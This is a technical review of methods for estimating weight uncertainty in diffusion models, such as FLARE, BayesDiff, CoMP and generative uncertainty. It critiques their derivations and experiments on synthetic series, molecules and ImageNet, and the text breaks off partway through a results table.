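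In the normal example, the variance of the predicted noise contains the factor $\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, which cancels the denominator exactly. But that model correctly assumes the data are normal, and a neural network's uncertainty is not guaranteed to fall off in the same way. If it does not, the score depends almost entirely on the starting noise. Under DDPM, that noise has hardly any connection with the finished sample, so the score could not pick out faulty samples.

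FLARE's scores do pick them out in the published plots, so either the networks' variance drops sharply at the noisiest steps or the experiments used different coefficients. The appendix in fact lists a second pair:

$$a_t = \frac{1-\beta_t/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{\beta_t/\alpha_t}$$

These do not reproduce the DDPM update. At a step with $\beta_t = 0.999$, this $a_t$ is about 0.03, while the one in the algorithm is about 32, so early contributions would shrink instead of growing. The choice determines which part of the chain the score reflects, so anyone reimplementing FLARE should check which pair the original code uses.

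### From a covariance to a score

FLARE's score for a sample is the trace of $\Sigma_0$, which is the sum of the variances of the sample's values. Gupta and colleagues suggest reporting the average variance, which is the trace divided by the number of values. For a series of 80 points with a trace of 0.8, the average variance is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1 at each point.

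Because FLARE's subset includes weights from earlier layers, the diagonal of $\Sigma_0$ also gives every point of a series its own variance, which a fully connected last layer alone can't do. But the plots colour each curve by its total score, so they don't show whether the variance identifies the faulty part of a curve.

Because $a_t$ and $b_t$ are single numbers, the trace has a recursion of its own, and someone who only wants to rank samples need not store the matrix. The expensive part is the projection. Solving a separate system of equations for every output value at every step is one way to compute it. The implementation notes describe another, which approximates $\Sigma_\theta$ by $r$ directions $u_i$ with variances $\lambda_i$:

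$$J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i\,(J_tu_i)(J_tu_i)^\top$$

Each $J_tu_i$ is the change in the predicted noise when the weights move along one direction. Automatic differentiation computes it without building $J_t$, using about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the denoiser. With 50 directions and 600 steps, one sample needs 30,000 of these calculations, whereas sampling alone runs the denoiser 600 times. A larger network does not need more of them, but each one takes longer, so Gupta and colleagues' statement that the amount of computation does not depend on the number of weights is true only of the number of calculations.

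### Following the derivative instead

One can also track how the sample itself depends on the weights and compute a covariance only at the end. *Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models* does this for maps of radio signal strength in cities. Let $G_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of the current noisy sample with respect to the last layer's weights. At each DDIM step,

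$$G_{t-1} = A_tG_t + B_t\,(S_tG_t + J_t)$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ are DDIM's coefficients for a network that predicts the clean sample. Here $J_t$ is that network's parameter Jacobian, and $S_t$ is the state Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its noisy input. The final covariance is $G_0\Sigma_\theta G_0^\top$. It accounts for the same weight errors acting at every step, including their effect on every later input.

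$G_t$ has a row for every value of the sample and a column for every uncertain weight, so it is manageable only because the last layer is small. The diffusion model works on each map in a compressed form with 12,288 values, so the method draws 16 samples from the final distribution and decodes them to get a variance for each location. With five DDIM steps, this took 1.25 seconds and 13.53 gigabytes of memory. Running the sampler with 16 randomly drawn sets of last-layer weights took 0.77 seconds and 6.76 gigabytes, although that version also used a simpler, diagonal covariance for the weights.

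The resulting maps showed high variance at the edges of buildings and in places without a direct line to the transmitter, where signal strength is hardest to predict. The researchers used these maps to choose where to measure, placing half of the measurements at random and the other half mostly where the variance was high, with a minimum distance between points. With 500 measurements, the normalised squared error of the reconstructed map was 0.00506, compared with 0.00557 for purely random locations. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the variance from that of the spacing rule.

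### The grid

Gupta and colleagues tested FLARE on four synthetic problems. In the simplest, the training data form nine clusters of 6,000 points each on a 3-by-3 grid. Neighbouring centres are one unit apart, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction. A generated point halfway between two neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from either, so it is clearly an error.

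In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of test with 25 clusters and explained why such points occur. Near the end of the chain, the ideal denoiser switches abruptly from pulling a point towards one cluster to pulling it towards the next. A neural network learns a smoother transition, so some points stop in between. They fall only between nearest neighbouring clusters, and become rarer with more training data or more widely separated clusters.

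More data helps, but the network's smoothness is partly why some samples land between clusters, and all plausible weights may share that smoothness. If they all left the same points between clusters, the variance across weights might not reveal them. FLARE still gave high scores to points between clusters under both DDPM and DDIM, and few of these points remained after filtering. This may be because a small change in the weights affects the predicted noise most where the denoiser's output changes quickly.

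Last-layer Laplace did worse on the grid than BayesDiff, which had already failed to flag the points between clusters. Last-layer Laplace apparently uses FLARE's recursion with only the last layer's weights uncertain, so its failure suggests that the choice of weights is the problem. On the grid, treating all the weights as uncertain clearly gives different estimates from treating only the last layer's that way, contrary to a result that *Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models* cites to defend its use of the last layer.

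Another comparison supports this reading. Gupta and colleagues ran BayesDiff's recursion with a Laplace approximation that used much fuller curvature, and treated the resulting uncertainty map as a reference. FLARE's map closely resembled the reference, but the map from ordinary BayesDiff, which uses a last-layer approximation, did not. Since the reference also tracks total variance, including weights from the whole network seems to matter more here than separating weight uncertainty from sampling noise. The evidence is a visual comparison on one small model.

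### Three kinds of time series

The other three problems use short synthetic series:

- **Sinusoids** have 10 points and follow one full sine wave or its mirror image, with some noise. A faulty series lies between the two shapes.
- **Chirps** have 80 points and oscillate faster and faster. Their amplitude, starting frequency and rate of acceleration vary.
- **Damped sinusoids** have 40 points and oscillate with shrinking amplitude.

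The training sets contain 5,000 sinusoids and 8,000 of every other kind of series, and the largest network has 72,496 weights. For each method, Gupta and colleagues kept the least uncertain half of the generated sinusoids, but only a quarter of the chirps, to make the plots less crowded.

To measure the effect, they trained a discriminator, a separate network that tries to tell generated series from training series. If the generated ones were perfect, its accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing. Gap closure is the share of the discriminator's advantage over guessing that filtering removes:

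$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{\lvert \text{Acc}_{\text{unfiltered}}-0.5\rvert-\lvert \text{Acc}_{\text{filtered}}-0.5\rvert}{\lvert \text{Acc}_{\text{unfiltered}}-0.5\rvert}$$

If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.55, filtering has closed 75 per cent of the gap. A negative value means filtering made the generated series easier to recognise. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make every improvement negative.

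The table gives the gap closure, with the discriminator's AUROC in brackets. The AUROC is the probability that the discriminator rates a training series as more realistic than a generated one, so here 0.5 is the best possible result.

| Task | BayesDiff | Last-layer Laplace | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids | 13.4% (0.615) | 47.2% (0.581) | 93.1% (0.500) |
| Chirps | 41.7% (0.662) | 59.1% (0.589) | 74.3% (0.535) |
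| Damped sinusoids | 10.4% (0.686) | −18.8% (0.775) | 85.0% (0.509) |

FLARE came first on all three tasks. On the chirps, it used a subset of weights less than half the size of the last layer, which suggests that where the uncertain weights are matters more than how many there are.

The paper's text and table disagree in two places. For FLARE's gain on damped sinusoids, the text gives 76.2 per cent and the table gives 85.0. Most other gains in the table have four decimal places but this one has only one, so someone may have revised it separately. A later version appeared in May 2026 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, but its abstract gives neither figure. FLARE comes first with either figure, but until the discrepancy is resolved, quoting the gain as 76 to 85 per cent is safest.

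The text also says that last-layer Laplace often underperforms, with negative or marginal gains, but in the table it beats BayesDiff on two of the three tasks and has a negative result only on damped sinusoids. Both methods treat just the last layer as uncertain, so the difference between them comes mainly from the recursion. Leaving out the sampling noise and BayesDiff's covariance term apparently helped on sinusoids and chirps but hurt on damped sinusoids. Switching from the last layer to a random subset helped on all three tasks.

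### How much the filtering test can show

The discriminator can detect lost variety more readily than inspecting the plots can. Suppose a filter kept only one of the two sinusoid shapes, and every series it kept was flawless. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of real and generated series could still reach 75 per cent accuracy by labelling the missing shape real and the other generated. FLARE's AUROC of 0.500 on sinusoids therefore makes it unlikely that the filter discarded one shape. The discriminator was strong enough to find some differences, since it separated the series that BayesDiff kept from real ones with an AUROC of 0.615.

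Some of the gain may come from having fewer samples. If the researchers trained a new discriminator for each filtered set, it had fewer generated series to learn from, which could lower its accuracy even if the filter were useless. The researchers could have measured this effect by discarding the same number of series at random. The effect should be about the same for all three methods, so it casts more doubt on the percentages than on the methods' ranking.

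Gupta and colleagues also resampled their results to check that the gains were consistent, and reported p-values between 0.0001 and about 0.02. Resampling the finished series doesn't show whether the gains would hold with a newly trained denoiser or a different random subset of weights. The choice of subset matters especially for FLARE, because two users with the same model could draw different subsets and rank the samples differently.

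Like AUROC, gap closure depends on the order of the uncertainty scores, not their size. The experiments support using the trace to filter small synthetic datasets, but Gupta and colleagues do not compare the variance with the actual spread of samples from different plausible networks. They leave images and series with several variables to future work, and acknowledge that estimating curvature is still demanding for very large models.

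The FLARE paper also leaves out a competing method that needs much less computation. Aithal and colleagues used only the trained weights and measured how much a sample's trajectory fluctuates over the last few denoising steps. On their synthetic datasets, filtering by this measure removed more than 95 per cent of the faulty samples and kept 96 per cent of the sound ones. FLARE's two baselines, BayesDiff and last-layer Laplace, both failed on the grid, so beating them there doesn't show that a weight posterior is worth the extra computation.

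### A test on molecules

A similar score worked on a realistic problem but failed on a harder one. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models*, Seij, Naesseth and colleagues (2026) used two existing models that generate three-dimensional molecules. Along each sample's path, they drew weights for the final layers from a Laplace approximation and measured the variance of the predicted noise, much as FLARE does in its one-step term. Their score is the plain average of this variance over the last 10 per cent of the steps, and it does not carry uncertainty forward from one step to the next.

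On QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, molecules with higher scores tended to be less stable. For the older of the two models, EDM, the rank correlation was −0.284, compared with −0.150 for a score based on the model's likelihood. Generating 20,000 molecules and keeping the 10,000 with the lowest scores raised the share of stable ones by about 10 per cent and lowered the share of distinct ones by about 1 per cent. On GEOM-Drugs, which contains larger, drug-like molecules, the same filter did no better than discarding molecules at random.

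The signal was strongest near the clean end of the chain, around step 91 of 1,000, and earlier denoising steps added little or nothing. With DDPM's schedule, however, FLARE's sum gives almost all its weight to those earlier steps and only about one hundred-thousandth to the last 100 steps combined.

Seij and colleagues also replaced the Laplace covariance with equal, independent variances for all the uncertain weights, which discards all the information about them from the training data. The score's correlation with stability hardly changed, from −0.284 to −0.269. They conclude that their score behaves more like a measure of sensitivity to small changes in the weights than like epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense. The same could be true of FLARE's score, which would be easy to test by replacing the curvature matrix with a constant.

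## Is the step-by-step calculation correct?

FLARE's recursion omits two effects on how much a sample varies across plausible weights. It ignores how the denoiser reacts when its input has already shifted, and it treats the weight errors at different steps as unrelated, although every step uses the same weights. Neither effect is small in principle. But filtering depends only on the order of the scores, and the recursion could rank the samples correctly even if it gets the size of the variance badly wrong.

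### The full first-order calculation

Run the sampler twice with the same noise draw, once with the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and once with slightly different weights $\hat\theta + \delta\theta$. Let $\delta x_t$ be the difference between the two noisy samples at step $t$. Both runs start from the same noise, so $\delta x_T = 0$. Both also add the same fresh noise at each step, and it cancels in the difference. The predicted noise differs between the runs because the weights differ and because, after the first step, the inputs differ too. For small differences,

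$$\varepsilon_{\hat\theta+\delta\theta}(x_t+\delta x_t,t) - \varepsilon_{\hat\theta}(x_t,t) \approx S_t\,\delta x_t + J_t\,\delta\theta$$

where $S_t$ is the state Jacobian and $J_t$ the parameter Jacobian. Putting this into the sampling rule gives

$$\delta x_{t-1} = (a_t I - b_t S_t)\,\delta x_t - b_t J_t\,\delta\theta$$

The same $\delta\theta$ appears at every step, because a network does not change its weights halfway through a sample.

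Write $A_t = a_tI - b_tS_t$, and let $M_t = A_1A_2\cdots A_{t-1}$ stand for what the remaining steps do to a disturbance that arises at step $t$. The covariance of the finished sample is then

$$\Sigma_0 = \sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_s b_t\, M_s J_s\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top M_t^\top$$

With 1,000 steps, this double sum has a million terms, one for every pair of steps. FLARE keeps only the 1,000 terms where $s = t$ and replaces each $A_t$ in them with the plain number $a_t$.

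Nobody has to add up a million terms. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues get the same result by tracking one more matrix, the covariance $C_t$ between the noisy sample and the weights. With DDPM's coefficients, their method, Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), becomes

$$C_{t-1} = A_tC_t - b_tJ_t\Sigma_\theta$$

$$\Sigma_{t-1} = A_t\Sigma_tA_t^\top - b_t\big(A_tC_tJ_t^\top + J_tC_t^\top A_t^\top\big) + b_t^2J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$$

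Setting $C_t$ to zero and $A_t$ to $a_tI$ turns the second line into FLARE's recursion.

Gupta and colleagues defend their shorter formula partly by saying it saves computing time, but the full version need not take much longer. Their implementation describes the weight covariance by $r$ directions $u_i$ and computes $J_tu_i$ for each direction at each step. One could instead keep track of the shift $g_i$ that each direction has caused in the sample so far, and compute $S_tg_i + J_tu_i$. Automatic differentiation gives this sum in a single pass, just as it gives $J_tu_i$ alone, so the number of passes stays the same. The full version only needs extra memory for $r$ shifts, each as large as a sample.

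### An example with a known answer

How much do the omissions matter? The normal example gives an exact answer, and a simpler version of it is enough here. The data have a known variance of 1, and the model has to learn only their mean $\mu$, which after $n$ observations has a posterior variance of $1/n$. None of the papers uses this example. The correct denoiser is

$$\varepsilon_\mu(x_t,t) = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mu\big)$$

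so $S_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ and $J_t = -\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$. With DDPM's coefficients the difference between two runs follows

$$\delta x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\delta x_t + \beta_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\delta\mu$$

A disturbance from step $t$ then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ on its way to the end, so step $t$ contributes $\beta_t\bar\alpha_{t-1}\,\delta\mu$ to the finished sample. Since $\beta_t\bar\alpha_{t-1} = \bar\alpha_{t-1}-\bar\alpha_t$, the contributions add up to

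$$\delta x_0 = (1-\bar\alpha_T)\,\delta\mu$$

and the variance is $(1-\bar\alpha_T)^2/n$. That is $1/n$ for practical purposes, as it should be: if the learned mean is too high by 0.1, every sample is too high by 0.1.

FLARE's recursion instead gives $\frac1n\sum_t\beta_t^2$. Without the state Jacobian, the weight of step $t$ is $\beta_t^2/(\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t))$, and the variance of the predicted noise is $\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)/n$, so each step contributes $\beta_t^2/n$. The table shows the effect of each of the two omissions separately. The linear schedule is DDPM's. The cosine schedule has 600 steps, like those in most of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, with $\beta_t$ capped at the usual 0.999.

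| State Jacobian | Weights along the chain | Linear, 1,000 steps | Cosine, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Same at every step (exact) | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Kept | Fresh at every step | $0.002/n$ | $0.002/n$ |
| Dropped | Same at every step | $101/n$ | $130/n$ |
| Dropped | Fresh at every step (FLARE) | $0.13/n$ | $2.8/n$ |

FLARE drops the state Jacobian, which makes the variance far too large, and treats the weights as if they were redrawn at each step, which makes it far too small. Because these errors partly cancel, the result is more accurate than it would be with either error alone, but it is still about seven times too small on one schedule and nearly three times too large on the other.

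How well they cancel depends on the sampler. Running the linear schedule with 2,000 steps and halving every $\beta_t$ hardly changes the samples and leaves the exact variance at $1/n$, but FLARE's figure falls by half, to $0.067/n$. On the cosine schedule, adding steps barely changes FLARE's figure, because the three noisiest steps alone contribute $1.87/n$, and their $\beta_t$ values are about 0.999, 0.75 and 0.56 however many steps there are.

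Kou and colleagues' recursion, BayesDiff, gives a variance of about 1 in this example under DDPM with the linear schedule, whatever the value of $n$. Its covariance term estimates the effect of the state Jacobian, but the recursion also adds $\beta_t$ for the injected noise. After later steps shrink them, these additions sum to $1-\bar\alpha_T$, which is the variance of the data. The weights contribute the $0.002/n$ in the second row. With 100 data points, that is 0.00002 out of a total of about 1.

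### Why fresh weights average out

The first two rows of the table differ for the same reason as in the earlier example of a sampler that adds $\theta/T$ at each of $T$ steps. When errors are drawn afresh at each step, they partly cancel, which divides the variance by $T$. The linear schedule behaves much like 500 equal steps, which gives the 0.002.

Control engineers had already met this problem. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, studied machines whose laws of motion are known only approximately, from data. They described those laws by a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and showed that common prediction methods in effect draw a new function at every time step. One of their examples is

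$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + w_k$$

with an unknown constant $\theta$ and ordinary random noise $w_k$. In the long run, a constant $\theta$ gives $x_k$ a variance of 400 times the variance of $\theta$. If $\theta$ changes at random from step to step, the figure is only about 10. Hewing and colleagues warn that such underestimates could lead to failures where safety depends on the prediction. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, extended the criticism from separate time steps to differential equations, which is the form that deterministic diffusion samplers approximate.

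Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues measured the effect on a generative model. They trained a flow-matching model on points from two clusters, fixed one starting noise, and ran the sampler 4,000 times, each time drawing one set of last-layer weights and keeping it for the whole chain. They used the variance of the 4,000 results as the reference. With 100 steps, BayesDiff gave 1/46 of the reference variance, while both versions of CoMP came within 1 per cent of it. When they varied the number of steps from 10 to 400, BayesDiff's estimate halved each time the steps doubled, while CoMP's stayed at the reference. They also proved that tracking the covariances between pixels, which BayesDiff leaves out, would not prevent this decline. Preventing it requires tracking the covariance between the sample and the weights.

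Their reference makes no linear approximation, so the agreement within 1 per cent also supports the first-order formula itself, at least for one starting noise on a simple problem. But the formula can fail. Hewing and colleagues' own linear method was almost perfect when the unknown number was an offset, but made significant errors when that number multiplied the state. In the earlier example with data at −1 and +1, a small change in the weights can flip a sample near the cut-off from one value to the other, and a derivative at the trained weights can't describe that jump.

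### What the state Jacobian does

In the normal example, FLARE multiplies an existing difference by $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ at each step instead of the correct $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, so it lacks the shrinkage that BayesDiff's covariance term supplies. The same problem occurs with other data near the start of the chain, where $x_t$ is almost pure noise whatever the data look like. The best prediction of the noise is then nearly $x_t$ itself, so the state Jacobian is close to the identity matrix.

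Later in the chain, the Jacobian depends on the sample. An example is a dataset with half its values at −1 and half at +1, at the point where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, about a hundred steps from the end of DDPM's schedule. If the noisy value is clearly on its way to +1, the ideal denoiser shrinks a small difference between two runs by about 2 per cent in the next step. If the value is exactly midway between −1 and +1, the same step enlarges the difference by about 16 per cent, because the denoiser pulls one run towards −1 and the other towards +1. FLARE applies the same factor in both cases, an increase of 0.1 per cent.

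Some evidence from practice supports keeping the term. *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts the paths of several moving agents. The model also outputs a variance for its noise predictions and carries it through the denoising steps. An ablation compared setting the state Jacobian to zero with keeping its diagonal. Keeping the diagonal significantly improved the probability that the model assigned to the true paths on every dataset. Omitting it makes the calculation more than four times as fast, but the variance can then grow too large, so the faster variant starts tracking it only partway through the chain. These variances come from a learned output rather than a weight posterior, but the later steps act on a disturbance in the same way whatever its source.

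### The defence of the missing term

Gupta and colleagues know that their recursion leaves out a covariance. Their derivation contains the term

$$-2a_tb_t\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(x_t,\; J_t(\theta-\hat\theta)\big)$$

which they then set to zero. (The main text prints it with a plus sign. The appendix has the minus sign, which is correct, since the sampler subtracts the predicted noise.) They give three reasons for dropping it.

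The first is a bound on the missing term. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so at any single step the missing term is limited by a combination of the two variances already in the recursion. This only rules out an unlimited error. When two contributions of equal size are perfectly correlated, the variance of their sum is twice the sum of their variances, and a chain has hundreds of contributions, so the total error can be much larger. The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in this covariance, and for the linear schedule they differ by a factor of about 750.

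The second reason is that the missing term goes to zero as training data accumulate and the posterior narrows. This does not show that the term is negligible, because everything else in the recursion also goes to zero, and a negligible term must become small relative to what remains. In Gupta and colleagues' own derivation, the missing term vanishes at the same rate as the term they keep. In the normal example, both are proportional to $1/n$, so their ratio is the same for a hundred observations as for a million.

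The third reason comes from an experiment. Gupta and colleagues fixed all the sampling noise, drew 128 sets of weights from a Laplace approximation with the full curvature matrix, and ran the sampler with each set. They used these runs to estimate the missing covariance at every step, then computed the score with and without it. Across 80 trajectories per dataset, including the covariance changed the score by an average of 0.003 per cent for the sinusoids and 0.005 per cent for the chirps. The largest change for any sample was below 0.03 per cent.

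These numbers are hard to reconcile with the normal example, where adding the covariance as Gupta and colleagues define it would raise the score on the cosine schedule from $2.8/n$ to about $24/n$, an increase of more than 700 per cent. A neural network is more complicated than a model with one unknown mean, and its errors at distant steps may have little to do with one another. But at neighbouring steps the denoiser receives similar inputs and uses the same weights, so its errors there should be strongly correlated. In many settings, chance alone should have produced a larger effect than the one reported, because two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.09 in a sample of 128.

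One possible explanation is that nearly all of the score came from the first denoising step. Every set of weights starts from the same $x_T$, so the covariance at that step is exactly zero. As the previous section showed, the cosine schedule can give this step a very large weight. If that happened here, the test barely checks the calculation at the other 599 steps. A breakdown of the score by step would show whether it did, but the paper does not give one.

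The test also omits the state Jacobian. Gupta and colleagues ran the full sampler with each set of weights, so the differences in $x_t$ were real. But for the denoiser's response they used only $J_t(\theta-\hat\theta)$, the change due to the new weights at the old input, and left out $S_t\,\delta x_t$, the change due to the new input. The recursion with the covariance added still multiplies existing variance by $a_t^2$. In the normal example it gives $18/n$ on the linear schedule, which is further from the true $1/n$ than the uncorrected $0.13/n$. So even if the measured covariance were as small as reported in every model, the experiment would not justify the recursion, because it tests only one of the two omissions and assumes the other is harmless.

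### Two comparisons with BayesDiff

The close match between FLARE's uncertainty map and the fuller-curvature reference can't validate FLARE's recursion, because the reference uses BayesDiff's recursion and so has the same faults. In the normal example, that recursion gives 1 under DDPM when the right answer is $1/n$, and no improvement in the curvature matrix would change this. The comparison also included maps from ordinary BayesDiff and from BayesDiff's recursion without the sampling noise. The latter bears most directly on the paper's main argument, since it shows the effect of removing only the sampling noise, but the paper's commentary does not discuss it separately.

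BayesDiff also failed on the grid under DDIM, which injects no noise, so injected noise cannot explain that failure. Using fresh weights at every step might be part of the reason. In the normal example, with DDIM and an 800-step cosine schedule as on the grid, BayesDiff's recursion gives about $0.0015/n$, which is about 1/650 of the correct value.

If every score were too small by the same factor, the ranking would not change. But BayesDiff estimates its covariance term from about ten random samples, and the relative error of that estimate grows as the standard deviation shrinks. If the variance is 650 times too small, the standard deviation is about 25 times too small and the relative error is about 25 times larger. Random error could then hide the real differences between samples. This is a conjecture about the grid, and one could check it by raising the number of random samples from ten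 to several thousand, which takes little compute for points on a plane. Even then, the restriction to the last layer might remain a problem.

### Weight error as extra noise

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* adopts independent errors deliberately, and uses them to change the samples instead of scoring them. It assumes that the predicted noise at each step equals the denoiser's output plus an independent normal error with variance $\tau_t^2$. The total random variance of a step then rises from $\sigma_t^2$ to

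$$\sigma_t^2 + b_t^2\tau_t^2$$

and the paper calls this variance inflation. Its remedy, UCD, estimates $\tau_t^2$ by running the denoiser ten times with dropout and reduces the injected noise to compensate.

The analysis of the finished sample keeps the state Jacobian and uses fresh weights, as in the second row of the table. It assumes limits on how much each step can stretch or shrink a disturbance, and uses them to bound the final deviation from above and below. The results on QM9 and GEOM-Drugs were good. A molecule counts as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds.

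| Generator | Stable molecules, QM9 | Valid molecules, QM9 | Stable atoms, GEOM-Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 82.0% to 87.2% | 91.9% to 94.3% | 81.3% to 83.5% |
| GeoLDM | 89.4% to 91.4% | 93.8% to 95.7% | 84.4% to 85.9% |
| RADM | 87.3% to 88.4% | 94.1% to 96.4% | 85.0% to 89.2% |

UCD also helped when the user asked for molecules with a given property. It lowered RADM's error on all six properties tested, for example from 458 to 439 millielectronvolts for the energy gap between two electron orbitals.

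It is less clear whether the theory explains these gains. An ordinary sampler uses the same trained network at every step. In the normal example, a network that has learned the wrong mean produces samples with a variance of exactly 1 around that mean. This variance is correct, so there is no inflation to remove, and reducing the noise would make the samples too similar without moving them closer to the truth. Treating the errors at each step as independent would be right for a sampler that switches units off at random each time, as in the dropout runs, but the original generators don't do this.

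The paper offers one piece of direct evidence that error accumulates. The more noise the researchers added to real molecules before EDM denoised them, the worse the results were. Any kind of denoiser error would produce this pattern, including an error that is identical in every plausible network.

Several other things could account for the improvement. The baseline figures come from the original papers, whereas the networks for UCD were trained with dropout. UCD also averages ten predictions at each step, which may be more accurate than one. Injecting less noise may itself help, because small displacements of atoms can break the rules of chemical bonding. A useful control would reduce the noise by the same average amount at every step without an uncertainty estimate. When the researchers replaced dropout with a last-layer Laplace approximation, the share of stable molecules from EDM rose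 only from 82.0 to 82.9 per cent. Either that approximation misses most of the relevant uncertainty, as they argue, or much of the gain with dropout came from something other than the uncertainty estimate.

### When the order survives

None of this shows that FLARE ranks samples badly. Return to the fuller normal example, in which the model learns both the mean and the standard deviation, and use DDIM. The exact variance of the sample from starting noise $z$ is $(1 + z^2/2)/n$. With DDIM's coefficients on the linear schedule, FLARE's recursion gives approximately

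$$\frac{0.034 + 0.0028\,z^2}{n}$$

FLARE's variance is about 30 times too small at $z = 0$ and about 94 times too small at $z = 3$. Between these two points, the exact variance grows by a factor of 5.5, while FLARE's grows by a factor of only about 1.75. But both increase with the distance of $z$ from zero, so they rank any set of samples in the same order, and filtering by either would discard the same ones.

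The molecular score of Seij and colleagues is a similar example with real networks. It carries no uncertainty from one step to the next, but it still correlates with sample quality.

With data at −1 and +1, the state Jacobian enlarges differences for samples near the cut-off and shrinks them for the others. Leaving it out therefore affects samples unequally, rather than rescaling them all by a common factor, and could change their order. The ambiguous samples near the cut-off are often the ones a filter should catch. FLARE still caught them on the grid, but the parameter Jacobian alone may not pick them out in a model of images.

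To test FLARE's scores directly, one could draw a few hundred sets of weights from the posterior that FLARE uses, restricted to the same random subset, and run the whole chain with each set for the same several hundred noise draws. This would give the true variance across the weights for each noise draw, up to sampling error. If FLARE's scores put the noise draws in nearly the same order as the true variance does, the wrong scale does not harm filtering. If the ratio of score to true variance is also roughly constant, a single correction factor would fix the scale. Computing the full first-order variance as well would show whether any disagreement comes from FLARE's two omissions or from the linear approximation.

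Gupta and colleagues came close to doing this. In their test of the missing covariance, they ran the sampler with 128 sets of weights and identical noise, so the spread of the finished series across those runs was the quantity FLARE is supposed to estimate. They report the covariance from these runs but not the spread.

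## What is gained by running the whole sampler with several sets of weights?

Running the whole sampler with several sets of weights shows how much a sample depends on the weights, without the approximations of the previous section. Jazbec and colleagues do this for large image models and call the result generative uncertainty. Their method clearly beat BayesDiff at filtering ImageNet images. But it also compares the finished images in a new way, so it takes some work to tell how much of the gain comes from the weights.

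### The same noise, several networks

The method needs a trained model, a last-layer Laplace approximation and an image encoder, which is a network that turns an image into a list of features. For each noise draw it works as follows:

1. Make a sample with the trained weights. This is the image the user receives.
2. Draw $M$ sets of last-layer weights from the Laplace approximation.
3. Run the whole sampler with each set, from the same noise draw, and keep that set from the first step to the last.
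4. Turn all $M+1$ images into features and measure how much the features vary.

Running the whole sampler with several sets of weights means filling in a few cells of one column in the earlier table of weights and noise draws, then measuring their spread. Each cell holds an image that the alternative network actually generates, so we don't need to linearize anything or carry variance from step to step. An early change in the sample affects every later prediction, and the weight errors at different steps stay correlated, as they should. Changing the weights can also cause jumps that a derivative can't describe, such as a cat turning into a dog.

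Jazbec and colleagues used DDIM and DPM-Solver, so they only had to reuse the starting noise.

The main error remaining in the calculation comes from using so few sets of weights. Jazbec and colleagues use $M = 5$ and, to save time, reuse the same five sets for every image. In the earlier example with normally distributed data, suppose the only alternative model has a mean that is too high by 0.1 and a standard deviation that is too high by 0.07. That model moves the sample at $z = 1$ by 0.17 but the one at $z = -1$ by only 0.03, although both have the same weight variance. This problem is probably milder for images, because the score combines many features and some of these chance differences cancel.

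### Features instead of pixels

If the grass behind a dog changes from one network to the next, the pixel variance is large, but the picture is no worse. Jazbec and colleagues therefore compare the images in the features of CLIP, the network trained on images and captions. If $v_k$ is the variance of feature $k$ across the $M+1$ images, the score is the entropy of a normal distribution with those variances:

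$$u(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \log\big(2\pi e\,(v_k + \sigma^2)\big)$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ keeps the logarithm finite when a feature does not vary at all. It also decides which differences count, since variances far below $\sigma^2$ barely change the score. (The paper's appendix sets $\sigma^2$ to 0.001, while its main text gives that value for $\sigma$.)

The logarithm makes the score depend on how the variance is spread over the features. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, a variance of 0.1 in a single feature raises the score by 2.3, while the same total variance, spread evenly over 100 features, raises it by 35. An image gets a high score mainly when many of its features change at once, which is more likely when the networks differ on what the picture shows than when they differ on one detail.

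To test how much the encoder matters, Jazbec and colleagues computed the disagreement directly in pixels and looked at the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring of 12,000 images. The pixel score mostly separated images with cluttered backgrounds from images with clear ones, as BayesDiff did on the same images. With CLIP features, the highest-scoring images had many artefacts, and it was often hard to say what they showed. The lowest-scoring images looked like clear, typical examples of their class.

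This comparison suggests that keeping one set of weights for the whole chain is not enough to produce a useful score for images. But the comparison relies on visual inspection, and the paper gives no FID for the pixel version. An FID would show how much keeping one set improves on BayesDiff when both methods work in pixels.

### The ImageNet test

For the main test, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images with each of two models, picking one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random for each image. They used each method to choose 10,000 images to keep. Precision and recall are percentages, and all figures are means of three runs.

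| Images kept | U-ViT: FID | Precision | Recall | ADM: FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.46 | 60.94 | 73.82 | 11.31 | 58.90 | 70.68 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.77 | 73.72 | 11.20 | 58.80 | 70.62 |
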